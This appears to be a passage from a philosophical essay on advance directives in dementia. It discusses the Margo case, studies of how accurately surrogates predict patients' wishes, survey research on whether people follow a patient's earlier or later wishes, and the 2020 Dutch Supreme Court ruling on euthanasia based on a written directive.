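In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's claims that people with dementia, like Margo, can't form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. She argues that this capacity combines the ability to hold values with the ability to work out how to act on them, and that dementia can destroy the second but leave the first. One of her examples is a patient who couldn't name the day of the week or find her way to the bathroom, but volunteered as a research subject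 because she wanted to help other people. Jaworska thinks such a patient's treatment should be based on her present values, with a surrogate doing the planning she can no longer do.

It isn't obvious that Margo herself qualifies, because she may only enjoy her paintings and her company rather than value them. Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, thinks Margo does value parts of her life, since she returns to them regularly and seems to find them important. Seana Shiffrin would not need to settle this, because she thinks a person's ability to make choices and control her experiences deserves protection even if it doesn't reflect deeper values.

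Jaworska also argues that when a patient no longer values anything, her present interest in surviving is more vital than her earlier self's interest in her life story not ending in a way she finds degrading. The earlier self's interest is serious, Jaworska grants, but a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. Jeff McMahan reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar patient. He gives priority to the earlier self because she was rational and because her part of the life was longer and more unified. But he also assumes that someone with severe dementia has no strong interest in staying alive, which is hard to believe of someone as cheerful as Margo.

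Dworkin's position matches the old-values reading. Jaworska's matches the new-values reading, since she asks the surrogate to work out what the patient's present values support. Dresser's is closest to the hindsight reading because she judges entirely from the present, although she asks what is good for Margo, not what Margo values. Margo's case has no coin toss to ignore, so the new-values and hindsight readings differ less here than they did for Mara, and Jaworska and Dresser will often recommend the same treatment. They could still disagree about a patient who would be more comfortable after a blood transfusion but still believes God forbids it.

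The earlier Margo might also have refused treatment because she wrongly expected to be miserable, much as Mara was wrong about the river projects in one version of her story. She might have wanted the antibiotics if someone had told her how happy she would be, and then even someone who judges by her old values should give them to her. But if she refused because she thought living without her intellect was degrading however pleasant it felt, knowing she would be happy would have made no difference. If a directive records only the refusal, her doctors have to guess which reason she had, so it is worth writing down the reasons too.

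### How well surrogates predict

When there is no directive, the old-values reading is only as useful as the surrogate's knowledge of the patient. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which patients chose treatments for imagined situations and surrogates tried to predict their choices. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

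Later work has found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median agreement of 71 per cent, ranging from 33 to 100. A 1994 study it covers found surrogates more accurate after earlier discussions, so talking may sometimes help. But according to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), research on couples found that people who had planned their own care in advance were not significantly better at reporting what their partners wanted.

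Knowing a patient seems to help surprisingly little in predicting her choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same team as the 2006 review, tested a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will end up able to reason, remember and communicate. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. Many of the cases were easy to predict, such as comas, which may be why both figures are higher than the 68 per cent in the 2006 review.

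Better predictions wouldn't settle whether to treat Margo. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that researchers have no way to determine what treatments patients want once they are incapacitated, so most studies compare the surrogate's prediction with a choice the patient made while well, which reflects the old values. If Margo's daughter knew those values perfectly, she would predict a refusal, and Dresser could agree with the prediction and still want to give the antibiotics. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that we should follow that decision. Accuracy studies bear only on the factual question. If the daughter answered "treat her" because her mother is happy now, these studies would count her answer as an error.

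### Whose wishes people follow

Researchers have asked ordinary people to choose between the two selves. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives* (2024), Toomey, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51. Each participant imagined that they, their best friend or a stranger called Robin might one day lose much of their mental ability and then develop a fatal but treatable illness. Participants said whether they or their friend would want treatment, while the researchers assigned Robin's preference at random. Participants watched a 30-second time-lapse video of nature to simulate the passing years. They then read that the person, now in their seventies with Alzheimer's disease, was asking for the opposite of what they had wanted before.

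Most participants followed the later wish, but less often when they were deciding for themselves.

| Person with dementia | Followed a later wish for treatment | Followed a later wish to refuse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% |

Participants were also more likely to think that the "true self", who someone really is deep down, survived dementia in another person than in themselves. For example, 75 per cent thought this of a happy Robin who now wanted treatment, while 51 per cent thought it of themselves in the same position. When the later wish was for treatment, participants who thought the true self had survived were more likely to grant it. In an earlier experiment by Brian Earp and colleagues, participants decided only for someone else, and the overwhelming majority of those who thought a patient was still her true self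 set aside her advance instructions.

Toomey and colleagues suggest that people know their own present convictions directly and notice how much the future patient would differ from them. With a friend or a stranger, they have less to compare, so they presume that the true self is still there. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Participants who decided for themselves had chosen the earlier preference and presumably agreed with it, whereas the researchers assigned Robin's earlier preference, and many who read about Robin would have disagreed with it. In addition, the patients who later wanted treatment were happy and those who refused it were depressed, so some participants may have been responding to the mood rather than the wish.

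These results raise a practical problem for substituted judgement. If surrogates readily follow a patient's present wishes, they may underestimate how often she would have wanted them to stick to her earlier ones. Like the experiments on personal identity, however, the results can't establish whose wishes ought to prevail.

The participants who decided for themselves were, like the earlier Margo, competent adults thinking about a future with dementia. Of those who would have refused treatment, 59 per cent still thought they should receive it if they later seemed happy and asked for it. Someone writing a directive could say whether she wants her doctors to follow it even if she later seems content. If she doesn't, respecting her earlier values might mean doing what she later asks.

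### The Dutch ruling

The same conflict has arisen in the Netherlands over euthanasia, where following a directive means actively ending a life. A nursing home doctor relied on a written statement to end the life of a woman with advanced dementia, who did not confirm the request at the time. Prosecutors brought a case against the doctor, but a district court ruled that she had acted with due care. The procurator general then asked the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

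The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that a doctor may grant a patient's earlier written request for euthanasia after dementia has left her unable to express her will. The court's summary, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), sets out the main conditions. The patient must have asked specifically for euthanasia in that situation, and she must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The court noted that such suffering usually comes from another physical illness, but accepted that advanced dementia can itself cause it. The doctor should consult two independent physicians instead of one.

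Even if the request is clear, the doctor may have to refuse when the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition doesn't match the one she described. The court also held that doctors may interpret an unclear statement using other evidence of what the patient intended, and it overturned a disciplinary decision that had not allowed this. Review committees relaxed their guidance for doctors that November as a result, as DutchNews.nl reported in *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020).

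Under the ruling, the earlier self can authorise her death, but only if the present patient is also suffering. A contented Margo would not qualify for euthanasia, however firmly she had once asked for it. But this condition applies only to euthanasia, so it wouldn't protect her if her directive had refused antibiotics instead. *No (true) right to die* notes that directives refusing treatment are largely accepted, while euthanasia based on a directive is much more controversial. This difference is odd if the only question is whose values count, since Margo would lose the same life either way. It makes more sense if doctors also need a strong reason to kill someone, even if she asked for it.

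### Where Margo differs from Mara

Mara remembers loving wilderness and can explain why she now prefers medicine. Margo, by contrast, has never reconsidered her view that life with dementia would be degrading, and she can no longer think about it. Asscher and van de Vathorst, in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, report an argument that dementia removes people's values rather than changing them. *New VSED Advance Directive*, which discusses directives that ask carers to withhold food and drink in late-stage dementia, similarly denies that a patient who reaches for food has changed her mind. She may only be hungry, and changing her mind would require a new attitude or belief about surviving into advanced dementia.

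Karin Jongsma concludes from this that the remaining values of people with dementia shouldn't override their earlier ones. An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may decide to care about other things, but people with dementia don't choose what they forget. Sergeant replies that nobody chooses most of their values. He imagines Carl, who watched his grandmother stop recognising him and told his doctor that he would not want life-extending care if he reached that stage. A car crash then erases Carl's memories of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of his old wishes, he no longer thinks that recognising his family should matter so much. Sergeant thinks it is clear that the doctor should respect the new preference, even though Carl didn't choose the change.

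Carl's case shows that an unchosen change can count. But after the crash he can still listen to his doctor, consider what he used to think and reject it. Sergeant also imagines that Carl forgets his grandmother because of Alzheimer's disease instead. In this version, Carl says that life is simpler and he has learned to enjoy what is left. He may be unable to understand what he used to fear, so nobody can find out whether he would still disagree with his earlier self if he knew everything his earlier self knew. His contentment is a good reason to keep him alive, but much weaker evidence that he has rejected his old values.

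Margo can neither release herself from her old decision nor think it over and change her mind, so some of the arguments that helped the later Mara are unavailable to her. In that respect, her earlier self has a stronger claim than the earlier Mara had. But Margo would have to give up her life, while the later Mara would only have had to give up some money for hospitals.

Margo's case also has no counterpart to Leo. Her refusal was an instruction, and she never offered anyone anything in return for carrying it out. Mara's reasons for sharing, such as fairness to someone who ran the same risk, therefore don't apply. Much of the reason for the rule about commitments is missing too, because letting Margo die of pneumonia wouldn't benefit a Margo who had stayed healthy.

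Following a patient's directive might help other people who are still well. A person who dreads dementia can live with less fear if she trusts doctors to follow her directive. If she expects them to ignore it, she has a reason to ask for euthanasia while she still can, and she may lose good months or years by doing so. She is then in a similar position to the young woman who would have given her savings to forests at once if she had not trusted her older self to do it later. In 2022, according to *No (true) right to die*, Dutch doctors performed euthanasia on 282 people with dementia who were still competent to ask for it and on only six people with advanced dementia on the basis of a directive. These figures don't show why people asked when they did.
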